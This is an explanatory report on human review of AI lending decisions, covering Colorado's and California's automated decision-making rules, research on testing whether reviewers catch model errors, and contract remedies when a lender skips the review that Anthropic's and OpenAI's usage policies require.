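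The software must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people or recommending a result. Summaries for human review are exempt unless the system also produces a recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. If the bank's model writes "four months of near-zero income, no evidence of future work", the first half is a summary and the second looks like an inference.

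When the software and the reviewer agree, it is hard to tell whether the output affected the outcome. The attorney general, who must write rules to implement the Act, addressed this in a draft of 6 October. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the draft presumes that the output materially influenced the decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matches it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off.

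Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the draft's presumption of influence "conflates correlation with causation" and seemingly erases the incentive to conduct human review. The first objection has some force, because even a perfect reviewer agrees with an accurate model in most files, and the draft would presume influence in all of those. The second is weaker, because the draft seems to reward careful review with good records. A bank can rebut the presumption if its officer read the file and recorded what she found, but would struggle to do so if she only clicked "confirm".

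The Act also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output to make them. Anthropic's policy allows lending decisions with human review, so it probably doesn't meet that last condition. So a provider that wants to stay outside the Act has some reason to ban lending decisions altogether, even if it suspects that customers will ignore the ban.

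### What a refused applicant can ask for

A company must notify people before it uses such software, but a prominent public notice is enough, such as a link beside the loan application form. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the software played. It must also explain how to get more information, correct personal data and request a review. A lender can put all this in the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires.

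People can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Correction doesn't help the plumber, because his bank statements are accurate and he needs someone to consider why his income stopped.

The company must offer an opportunity for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act defines this as review by an individual with "authority to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision" who:

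- "considers relevant, available primary evidence"
- "is trained to conduct the review"
- "does not default to the system output"
- "has access to sufficient information to understand" the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of inputs, and the principal factors behind it

This wording is much more exact than Anthropic's "meaningfully". A reviewer who read only the model's recommendation would not meet the requirement, however much authority they had. Unlike Anthropic's policy, the Act also requires providers that sell software for these decisions to give customers instructions for human review, where applicable, and to disclose known limitations. A loan officer could then learn what kinds of mistakes to look for.

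The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the attorney general's first draft rules, added detail in August. Where feasible, the reviewer must not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Management may not steer her decision, and she may not use automated decision-making software to help her. The company has 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the evidence. It must also keep a record of when she did the review, what evidence was available and why she reached her decision.

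Crenshaw complains that the October version is still too prescriptive because the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That summary omits three parts of the definition: the reviewer must consider primary evidence, must not default to the output, and must have access to enough information to understand it.

Under the August draft, whether review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the harm, its reversibility, the cost of review and the company's size. The company has to show that review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, such as housing. A van loan probably doesn't qualify for that presumption, but a bank would find it hard to argue that a ten-minute review of the plumber's file is too costly.

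One example in the draft shows how little a review might involve. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card because her credit score is too low. She asks for a review, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her score was below the threshold. The reviewer does not have to look at the underlying evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence.

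The draft treats a case differently if the software lacked important information or the circumstances were unusual. The review would then probably include new evidence from the affected person. So the plumber should mention the hospital letter in his request. If he only writes "please reconsider," the reviewer might just check that the software was working.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so the plumber can't sue under it, though he keeps any rights he has under other laws. The Act treats violations as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the vendor GLACIS (2026).

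Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation if he thinks a fix is possible. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The requirement expires in 2030. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law department's extra work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need two-fifths of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department is unlikely to inspect many banks' reviews unprompted.

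The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wants the rules to apply no earlier than twelve months after publication. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for any violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction.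 xAI was to file that request or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. However, the April order concerned the 2024 Act, and whether it also protects companies that violate the new Act is unclear. The new Act leaves discrimination to existing Colorado law, so xAI would probably need different arguments against it.

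### Contracts that shift liability

The Act limits how far a provider and its customer can shift liability for discrimination to each other. If someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision the software materially influenced, fault is divided between the two companies according to their relative responsibility. The provider is liable only to the extent the customer used the software in a way the provider had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

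A contract term between the provider and the bank is "contrary to public policy and void" if it protects either company from paying damages for its own part in the discrimination. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $40,000 and finds the provider a quarter at fault. The provider owes $10,000 and can't enforce an indemnity clause requiring the bank to reimburse it.

As an exception, an indemnity that protects the provider can stand if the provider gave the customer the required documentation and the customer used the software in a way the provider had not intended, marketed or contracted for. A provider whose usage policy allowed lending only with review might argue that lending without review is such a use. That argument would be weaker if the provider had advertised its model to banks as a way to make loan decisions without staff.

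The Act does not otherwise limit contract terms between businesses, so the duty to review remains enforceable, as do indemnities for claims that don't involve discrimination. If the plumber's refusal was careless but not discriminatory, this part of the Act would not stop the provider from making the bank cover the provider's losses. Both companies may also insure themselves against discrimination claims.

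### California's test for a human decision

California's rules apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
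- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The second condition resembles the stricter reading of Anthropic's clause. The plumber's loan officer has authority and probably knows how to use the recommendation, but she hasn't analysed the hospital letter, which is clearly relevant, so her 90-second review should fail the test.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the decision falls outside the rules, and the business doesn't have to notify the applicant in advance, explain how the software reached its output, or offer an opt-out or appeal. This gives businesses an incentive to add a reviewer, as European law does.

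This isn't necessarily bad for applicants. An officer who meets California's test has read the relevant evidence before the refusal takes effect, without the applicant having to ask. But the applicant loses the chance to have a second person correct the officer's mistakes, and may not learn that software was involved.

The greater danger is that a business will claim the exemption without meeting its demanding test. Proper review of 1,000 loan files at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, while clicking through them at ninety seconds each takes 25. A bank that clicks through its files is still subject to the rules, but if it believes or pretends that it is exempt, it won't send applicants the notice. Applicants are best placed to report the violation, but without the notice they may not know there is one.

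A business can't avoid being covered by Colorado's law as easily, because the law includes software that only guides or assists a decision. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to avoid coverage unless the reviewer's work shows that the software's output didn't materially influence the result.

Colorado's law also applies to businesses of any size. California's applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. California's law doesn't cover insurance or public benefits. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado also covers some data that California's rules exempt. The difference matters for banks because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of the data in ordinary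 consumer loan applications. That exemption may not apply to the plumber, because he wants the van for work.

### The plumber's refusal in both states

Suppose the bank refuses the plumber on 11 January 2027, after the loan officer spends ninety seconds on his file. In Colorado, the bank would probably have to treat him as a consumer even though he is self-employed, since the Act includes individuals whose eligibility a company evaluates. The refusal matches the model's recommendation, and nothing shows that the officer looked at other evidence, so under the October draft the model would be presumed to have materially influenced the decision.

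The bank has until 10 February to explain the refusal. If it explains on that day and the plumber immediately asks for a review, the August draft gives it until 27 March to respond. Suppose a different reviewer then reads the hospital letter and the maintenance contract, and approves the loan. By then the plumber may have lost the maintenance work, which was due to start in February. The draft tells companies to suspend an adverse decision during the review where possible. That could keep a tenant in her flat, but it wouldn't give the plumber the money for a van.

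In California, assuming the rules cover the bank and the applicant's data, the result depends on how the bank classifies the officer's ninety-second review. If the bank admits that the software made the decision, it was required to notify the applicant in advance and offer him either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. The opt-out would have let him request a decision made without the software before the bank refused him. If the bank wrongly counts the officer's click as human involvement, he gets neither option, though the rules entitle him to one.

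| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | Software materially influences the decision | Software substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice beforehand | A public notice is enough | Detailed notice, including how any opt-out works |
| Access to a person | On request after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with some exceptions |
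| Effect of adding a reviewer | Rules still apply if the output materially influences the decision | Rules no longer apply if she meets the three conditions |

### Who asks, and who is missed

These rights don't begin until January, so nobody knows yet how many people will use them. Colorado's official reports may not include that number. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and the time companies received to fix violations, but need not report how many people requested a review or how many decisions changed. Both numbers matter because, as with health insurance appeals, a high reversal rate among the few who appeal reveals little about everyone else.

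In the earlier illustrative example, 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. A reviewer who reads every file catches 30 of the wrong refusals and approves 20 people who would default. Now suppose the bank reviews a file only on request, and 20 of the wrongly refused applicants and 45 of the others ask. The reviewer spends half an hour on each request and has new evidence from the applicant, so she catches 70 percent of the 20 wrong refusals.

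| | Review of every refusal | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 1,000 | 65 |
| Reviewer's time | 167 hours | 33 hours |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 30 | 14 |
| Correct refusals wrongly reversed | 20 | 2 |

Review on request corrects less than half as many wrong refusals, but it takes a fifth of the time. It would correct 30 if about 43 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants asked for it.

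Part of the advantage of review on request is that the reviewer receives information that neither the model nor the first loan officer used. The refusals under review are also more often wrong, 31 percent in the example compared with 10 percent of all refusals, so the reviewer is more likely to stay alert. This depends on people with good cases being more likely to ask for a review, which they may not be if they don't understand the refusal letter.

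Applicants also need to know what to challenge. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's draft, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A job applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has little to investigate. If she learns that the employer required twelve months of relevant experience and counted only four, she can check the record and send proof of the missing months. Likewise, the plumber will know to send the hospital letter only if the bank tells him that the gap in his income was the problem.

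Even good explanations won't help people who never ask for a review. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and others will assume that the computer was right. Review on request also won't catch loans that the bank should have refused, because few borrowers appeal an approval.

Review on request can also leave a faulty system's mistakes in place for people who don't ask for a review. Suppose a bank's model misreads a common type of bank statement and wrongly refuses loans to 300 people, 15 of whom ask for a review. Under the August draft, the reviewer may have the software corrected and the decision made again, but the bank doesn't have to reopen the other 285 refusals. A reviewer who read every file would have more chances to notice the pattern, but only if she opened the statements.

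A Colorado bank that uses Claude will have to review each recommendation before acting on it and may have to offer the applicant a second review afterwards. Colorado's law gives the applicant no right to the second review if the model didn't materially influence the decision, which is easier for the bank to show if the first review was good.

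## Proposals for testing whether human review works

Colorado's law describes meaningful review in detail, but a company can follow it without learning how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Most rules on human review have the same gap. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. None required an agency to test how well its staff worked with an algorithm before using it.

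### Green's critique and his alternative

Green's main objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention rates. Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to find its errors.

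Requiring review that doesn't work can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than those who used it. He also rejects frequent overruling as a remedy, arguing that an agency that trusts an algorithm so little should improve it or stop using it.

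He would instead make the agency justify the system before using it. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would assess how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little judgment, while people alone would make decisions that need a lot of judgment if the algorithm is unreliable. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if experiments showed it improved their decisions.

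Those experiments would start with laypeople in a laboratory and move on to the staff who would use the system. The agency would then publish its evidence and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A bank could run the same experiments, though it has no elected body to approve the results. The decision to refuse the plumber a loan depends on an unexplained gap in his income, so it needs individual judgment. Under Green's test, loan officers would make that decision without the model unless a trial showed that they decided better with it.

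### Replies to Green

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. In some tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the software narrowed the options and a person chose among those left. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. On this view, the useful question is which conditions make oversight work.

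The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective review from the same research in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the job. Advisers at Poland's job centres lacked the freedom to disagree. They could formally override a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed to meet the condition on intentions because targets rewarded staff for issuing many debt notices rather than accurate ones.

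Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that reviewers catch errors, so they complement Green's demand for evidence without replacing it.

A stronger objection is that Green would leave decisions to people until someone proves that an algorithm helps. That makes sense if people decide well, but the human underwriters at the car lender had more defaults than the algorithm. A bank that kept its officers and dropped its model could end up making more errors than a bank with untested review. Green's approach would delay some good systems as well as prevent some bad ones.

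### Oversight tests and the AI Act

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for randomised trials as part of the checks that high-risk systems undergo before use. It argued that a system shouldn't be used in its current form if reviewers couldn't prevent its biases. In ZEW's *Human Oversight of AI Done Right*, the economist Johannes Walter also recommends empirical tests and says Article 14 of the Act should acknowledge that oversight can fail. Article 14 as adopted doesn't require a trial.

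*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains why regulators may prefer checklists to trials. An auditor can quickly confirm that a loan officer has had training on automation bias and that the system has a stop button. A trial needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat it after software updates or staff changes. Small businesses would struggle most with the cost.

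Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with a trial where the checklist gives an unclear result. But a bank can meet every item on the checklist while its officers miss most wrong refusals, so a clear result is weak grounds for skipping the trial. The number of people affected and the harm an error does would be better criteria for deciding when to run one. *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (Baldini, 2025) proposes using the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. That might spare small firms some of the expense.

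In May 2026 the EDPS published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It includes questions on whether the institution measures its error detection rate, override frequency, reaction times and agreement between reviewers. The EDPS presents it as a self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, and sets no passing score.

### What time, overrides, agreement and appeals can show

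A court in Los Angeles illustrates these measures, although its reviewers were not checking an AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies lawsuits by companies that buy old debts. If the debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the company's paperwork before a judge grants one.

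Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. The court's research attorneys average about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files of about 55 pages. Law students trained by the researchers took 14 minutes. A very short time, such as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, can show that a review was nominal, but a long time proves little because the officer may have left the file open during a phone call. A rule that rewards long reviews would also penalise a bank whose software helped its officers find the right page faster.

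An override rate of zero is also a warning sign. The court rejected none of 92 requests, although the researchers found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Other rates are much harder to interpret. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 loan files and two officers each overrule it 50 times, a rate of 5 percent. If the first officer overrules all 50 wrong outputs, no errors remain. If the second overrules only correct outputs, the AI's 50 errors remain and the officer adds 50 more.

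An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95 percent of cases, according to the EDPS. As with the loan officer who followed her model in 99.9 percent of files, what this figure means depends on how often the system is wrong. If it were wrong in 20 percent of cases, the officers would have missed at least three-quarters of its errors.

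*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows how much the rate at which reviewers reject AI flags can vary within one workplace. Reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags from several AI checkers, but accepted 75 percent of flags about how the product looked. In a blind test, only 46 percent of product flags were right. If that also held for the flags the reviewers saw, they accepted at least 29 wrong product flags for every 100 they reviewed.

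Agreement between reviewers is misleading if they have all seen the same AI output. In the same study, two reviewers who couldn't see the AI's flags marked the product as wrong in 26 percent of scenes on average, with one marking far fewer than the other. When reviewers could see the flags, their rates were close together and the majority marked 58 percent of the scenes. The flags made the reviewers' judgments more similar, but not necessarily more accurate. Agreement is more informative when two people decide without seeing the AI's answer or each other's.

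Even then, some agreement is due to chance. Two officers who each confirm a random 95 percent of refusals will agree on about 90 percent of files. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa. The law students in Los Angeles agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a company had proved the balance owed, but their kappa was 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

As the health insurance cases showed, reversals on appeal cover only people who object. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to just 6 percent of debt collection suits. Worledge and colleagues learned much more by re-examining 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4 percent should have failed, 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent needed corrections before judgment.

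A bank could re-examine a random sample of its decisions in the same way. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example and says that the sample should include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. But this check finds errors after they have taken effect, and it does not help people whose files are not sampled. It also depends on the accuracy of the second review. Worledge and colleagues had three people assess each case and used the majority view. At a bank, three experienced loan officers could judge whether a refusal fitted the evidence and the bank's lending policy, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

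### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch errors by giving them cases whose right answer it already knows. Airports have done this since the 1990s with threat image projection, which superimposes an X-ray image of a threat, such as a weapon, on the image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the threat, so the test also trains them. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) extends the technique to three-dimensional scans.

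A bank could prepare 100 loan files in which refusal is clearly wrong under its own lending policy, because each contains evidence in the applicant's favour, such as a plumber's hospital letter and maintenance contract. It would attach an AI recommendation to refuse and mix the files into the officers' ordinary work. It would also have to make sure the test didn't send letters to real applicants or affect their credit records.

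If the officers catch 30 of the 100 wrong refusals, their measured catch rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 percent. The width of that interval depends heavily on the number of files.

| Wrong refusals planted | Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% |

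Twenty test files may be the most a bank can reasonably give one loan officer, which is too few to rank her against her colleagues, but a department can be tested on a hundred files spread among its officers, enough to show whether it misses most of the planted errors.

The bank must also plant correct refusals, because an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all the wrong ones. Suppose it plants 100 correct refusals and the officers reverse two. The false reversal rate is 2 percent, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 7 percent. That uncertainty matters because most of the AI's outputs are correct. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, then in 1,000 ordinary files these officers would correct between 11 and 20 errors and add between 5 and 67. The test shows that they miss most wrong refusals, but not whether their review does more good than harm. If the bank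 planted 1,000 correct refusals and the officers reversed 20, the estimate of added errors would narrow to between 12 and 29, so a bank needs to plant many more correct refusals than wrong ones.

Testing reviewers on both wrong and correct outputs also separates skill from willingness to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person weighs the evidence that something is wrong and acts once it is strong enough. In the standard mathematical model, an officer who catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly reverses 2 percent of correct outputs is about as good at telling errors from correct outputs as one who catches 60 percent and wrongly reverses 10 percent. The second officer just acts on weaker evidence. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore double the catch rate and still lead to more errors overall, because staff would also reverse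 more correct outputs.

Planted cases also have weaknesses. Officers may recognise them, perhaps because the supporting documents are too neat. The bank can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and real wrong refusals may lack a letter that explains everything. Planting also makes errors more common, which keeps officers alert. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 10,000 files, adding 100 wrong refusals almost doubles the rate at which officers meet an error. The EDPS recommends planted cases partly for this effect, but the measured catch rate may fall once the planting stops.

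### Changes to review that researchers have tested

Once a bank can measure how well human review works, it can compare ways of doing it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends experiments that compare people working alone, people who see an AI's prediction, and people who also see the evidence behind it. The experiments would also test whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others, which the average rate at which reviewers catch AI errors would not show.

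One option is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the AI's answer. There is good reason to think that seeing it first harms her judgment. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that tutors who saw a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66 percent of the time, and online participants 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary judgment improved results, but it barely reduced the effect of wrong advice among the six radiologists who read mammograms before seeing the AI's answer. A first judgment only helps if the reviewer sticks to it when she is right. Recording one also takes time, though it shows the bank how often the AI changes an officer's mind.

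Showing reviewers arguments for both answers has had mixed results. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers, which improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A loan officer who reports having looked into an AI system's refusal may therefore have found only reasons to agree with it.

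Pointing reviewers to evidence looks more promising. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries neither saved time nor improved quality.

In their own trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then worked through 12 debt cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half worked alone. The others saw both an AI's recommendation on each legal requirement and quotations linked to their source pages. Students with the AI were 26 percent faster and, averaged across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate.

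| Defect in the company's case | Defective cases rejected: without AI | With AI | Sound cases accepted: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Company could correct it | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The first two rows are based on only 11 and 18 reviews of defective cases, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they accepted some that students working without the AI avoided. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but these differences could be due to chance.

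This result shows that Green's claim that checking an algorithm is harder than doing the task doesn't always hold. Like a marked spot on a mammogram, the date of a debtor's last payment is quick to check once the software has opened the right page. Errors on the requirement that depends on that date fell by 47 percent. Opening the right page doesn't help when the decisive document is missing from the files the software reads, as the plumber's hospital letter was.

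Giving reviewers evidence they can't easily check may even do harm. In the diagnosis experiment described earlier, citations made physicians much more likely to accept wrong advice. The EDPS cites another study, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when given wrong recommendations with simple explanations. A lending model should therefore link each reason for refusal to a line in the applicant's bank statements, so that the loan officer can quickly check it.

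There is much less direct evidence for limiting caseloads. The EDPS checklist includes setting a maximum workload per shift but contains no test results. In Los Angeles, students without AI rejected 73 percent of the cases that should have failed, while the court rejected none of the six in its sample. The students had up to ten minutes instead of about four, but they also had a checklist and knew they were in a study, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference. A bank could isolate the effect of extra time by randomly assigning half its officers 24 files a day and the other half 48, and planting the same wrong and correct refusals in both groups' files.

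## A lender that skips the review: is it a breach, and should it be?

Suppose a small-business lender pays an AI provider $300,000 a year. In one year the model recommends refusing 12,000 loan applications, and an employee signs off each refusal in six seconds, which takes 20 hours in total. Reviewing each file for ten minutes would have taken 2,000 hours. At $45 an hour for the employee's time, the lender saved about $89,000 by not reading the files.

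### Four ways to fail the review clause

The usage policy binds the lender through the main contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to use its models only in compliance with the usage policy, and OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from using the service in a way that violates OpenAI's policies. New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Claims of Breach* (1998) defines a breach as any failure, even an accidental one, to perform a contract as agreed.

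Whether the lender failed to perform depends on what went wrong with the review, and the two providers' wording gives different answers.

| What happened to the 12,000 refusals | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sent them and nobody looked | Breach | Breach | Software settings |
| A temporary worker with no training or experience in lending read each file for ten minutes | Breach | Probably no breach | Staff records |
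| An experienced officer read each file but could not change the result | Breach | Arguable | System permissions |
| An officer with authority clicked "confirm" after six seconds | Breach, if the click was the whole review | Arguable | Timestamps |

Using the temporary worker clearly breaches Anthropic's policy, but the worker may help applicants more than the officer who just clicks through. Someone who spends ten minutes on the plumber's file could well find his hospital letter, even without knowing much about credit.

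The lender could argue that review was left to its discretion, because Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating "where human review is appropriate". That general sentence probably doesn't override a specific requirement for credit decisions. The lender could also argue that "meaningfully" is too vague to enforce. Courts often read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, but Anthropic's terms treat neither side as the drafter, so the lender can't count on that rule.

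The lender's best defence may be that officers read the files in another system before opening the confirmation screen, so the six seconds measure only the final click. It would then need document logs or notes to show that they had read them.

OpenAI's detailed clauses come from a version that took effect on 31 May 2025, according to the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement*. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, based on an August 2026 copy, reports that OpenAI still limits liability to twelve months' fees and can suspend customers who violate its policies. Other clauses may have changed.

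The May 2025 text binds a customer to the policies in force when it last signed an order or renewed. OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy might therefore not apply to the lender until it renews, but the previous policy also required human review of high-stakes decisions.

### Suspension and termination

Suspension is the provider's quickest remedy. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer or any of its users is violating the usage policy. It doesn't have to show that the violation is serious or cost anyone money, and it owes the customer nothing for the interruption. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI may also suspend a customer that violates its policies, but its wording requires an actual violation, so it takes more risk if it acts on a suspicion that proves wrong.

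Suspension can also affect companies that did nothing wrong. If a software firm builds a lending product on Claude and sells it to forty banks, the firm is Anthropic's customer and the banks are the firm's users. If one bank skips the review, Anthropic has grounds to suspend any part of the firm's access, including the part that serves the other thirty-nine.

Under its usage policy, Anthropic may respond to even a suspected violation with warnings, throttling, limits, suspension or termination. But the commercial terms require Anthropic to give 30 days' notice if it ends the contract without a reason, or to describe the breach and give the lender 30 days to fix it if it ends the contract for a material breach. Since both routes take 30 days, Anthropic has little reason to choose the second, which could fail if it can't prove a material breach.

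Whether a breach is material matters more under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, which doesn't let OpenAI end the contract early without a reason. OpenAI may terminate if the lender materially breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days of receiving written notice. The rest of any minimum spending the lender committed to is then due immediately. A lender that had committed to spend $300,000 a year for three years would owe $600,000 if OpenAI terminated after the first year, even though it could no longer use the service.

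Neither company defines what fixing a missed review involves. Reviewing future refusals would take the lender about 167 hours of reading a month, or roughly one more officer. Reading the 12,000 past files within 30 days would take twelve or thirteen officers working full time. A lender would prefer to review only future refusals, which would do nothing for the people it has already refused.

Customers with enough bargaining power can negotiate these remedies away. The version of OpenAI's agreement approved for US federal buyers in April 2026 still requires the customer to follow OpenAI's policies, but it drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and narrows OpenAI's right to suspend service. OpenAI must also keep providing the service during a dispute. A federal agency that skipped a review would be in breach, as the lender is, but OpenAI would have far less power to respond.

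### When a missed review is a material breach

After a minor breach, the other side can claim compensation but must keep performing its part of the contract; only a material breach allows it to stop. To decide whether a breach is material, American courts often use the five factors in section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. New Jersey Courts list the factors in full, and both the provider and the lender could use each one to support their case.

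| Factor | The provider's argument | The lender's argument |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the provider loses | It agreed to supply lending recommendations only if a person reviewed them | It received the full $300,000 |
| Whether money can make up for the loss | Damage to its reputation is hard to price | The lender must cover outside claims anyway |
| How much the lender would forfeit | It can switch to another model | It may owe its unpaid minimum spending |
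| How likely the lender is to fix the failure | It saves $89,000 a year by not reading files | One more officer would cover future refusals |
| Whether the lender acted in good faith | Managers set a quota that left six seconds per file | The quota was a mistake, and managers changed it when they found out |

The six-second reviews look like a material breach if managers knew about them, because the lender would then have planned the failure and repeated it 12,000 times. The breach is probably also material if nobody looked at the refusals or the officer could not change them, because the review could not then correct an error. A software fault that sent out one working day's refusals, about 48 letters, would more likely be a minor breach if the lender quickly reported and fixed it.

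The temporary worker is the hardest case. According to New Jersey Courts, a party has substantially performed a contract if it made a good-faith effort that achieved the contract's essential purpose. A lender that honestly thought careful reading was enough could argue that it met this standard, especially if the worker had corrected some refusals. A hospital that used an unlicensed person for triage would have more trouble arguing this, because licences are meant to protect patients from dangerous mistakes.

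These predictions are uncertain. *Dissecting Contract Breach Terminology Warranties and Remedies Part One* (2023) criticises section 241 for not specifying how many factors a party must satisfy, and finds that judges rarely use them. The Oregon decision reproduced in Hall Approved's *Burgess v. North Bend School District 13* does cite the factors, and treats materiality as a question of fact. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration, so an arbitrator rather than a jury would normally decide that question.

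If a provider terminates a contract over a breach that a court later finds immaterial, the provider can itself be in material breach. In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*, reproduced by Chicago-Kent College of Law, the court warned that deciding for oneself that a breach is material is "fraught with peril". This gives OpenAI a reason to suspend the lender and collect evidence before terminating.

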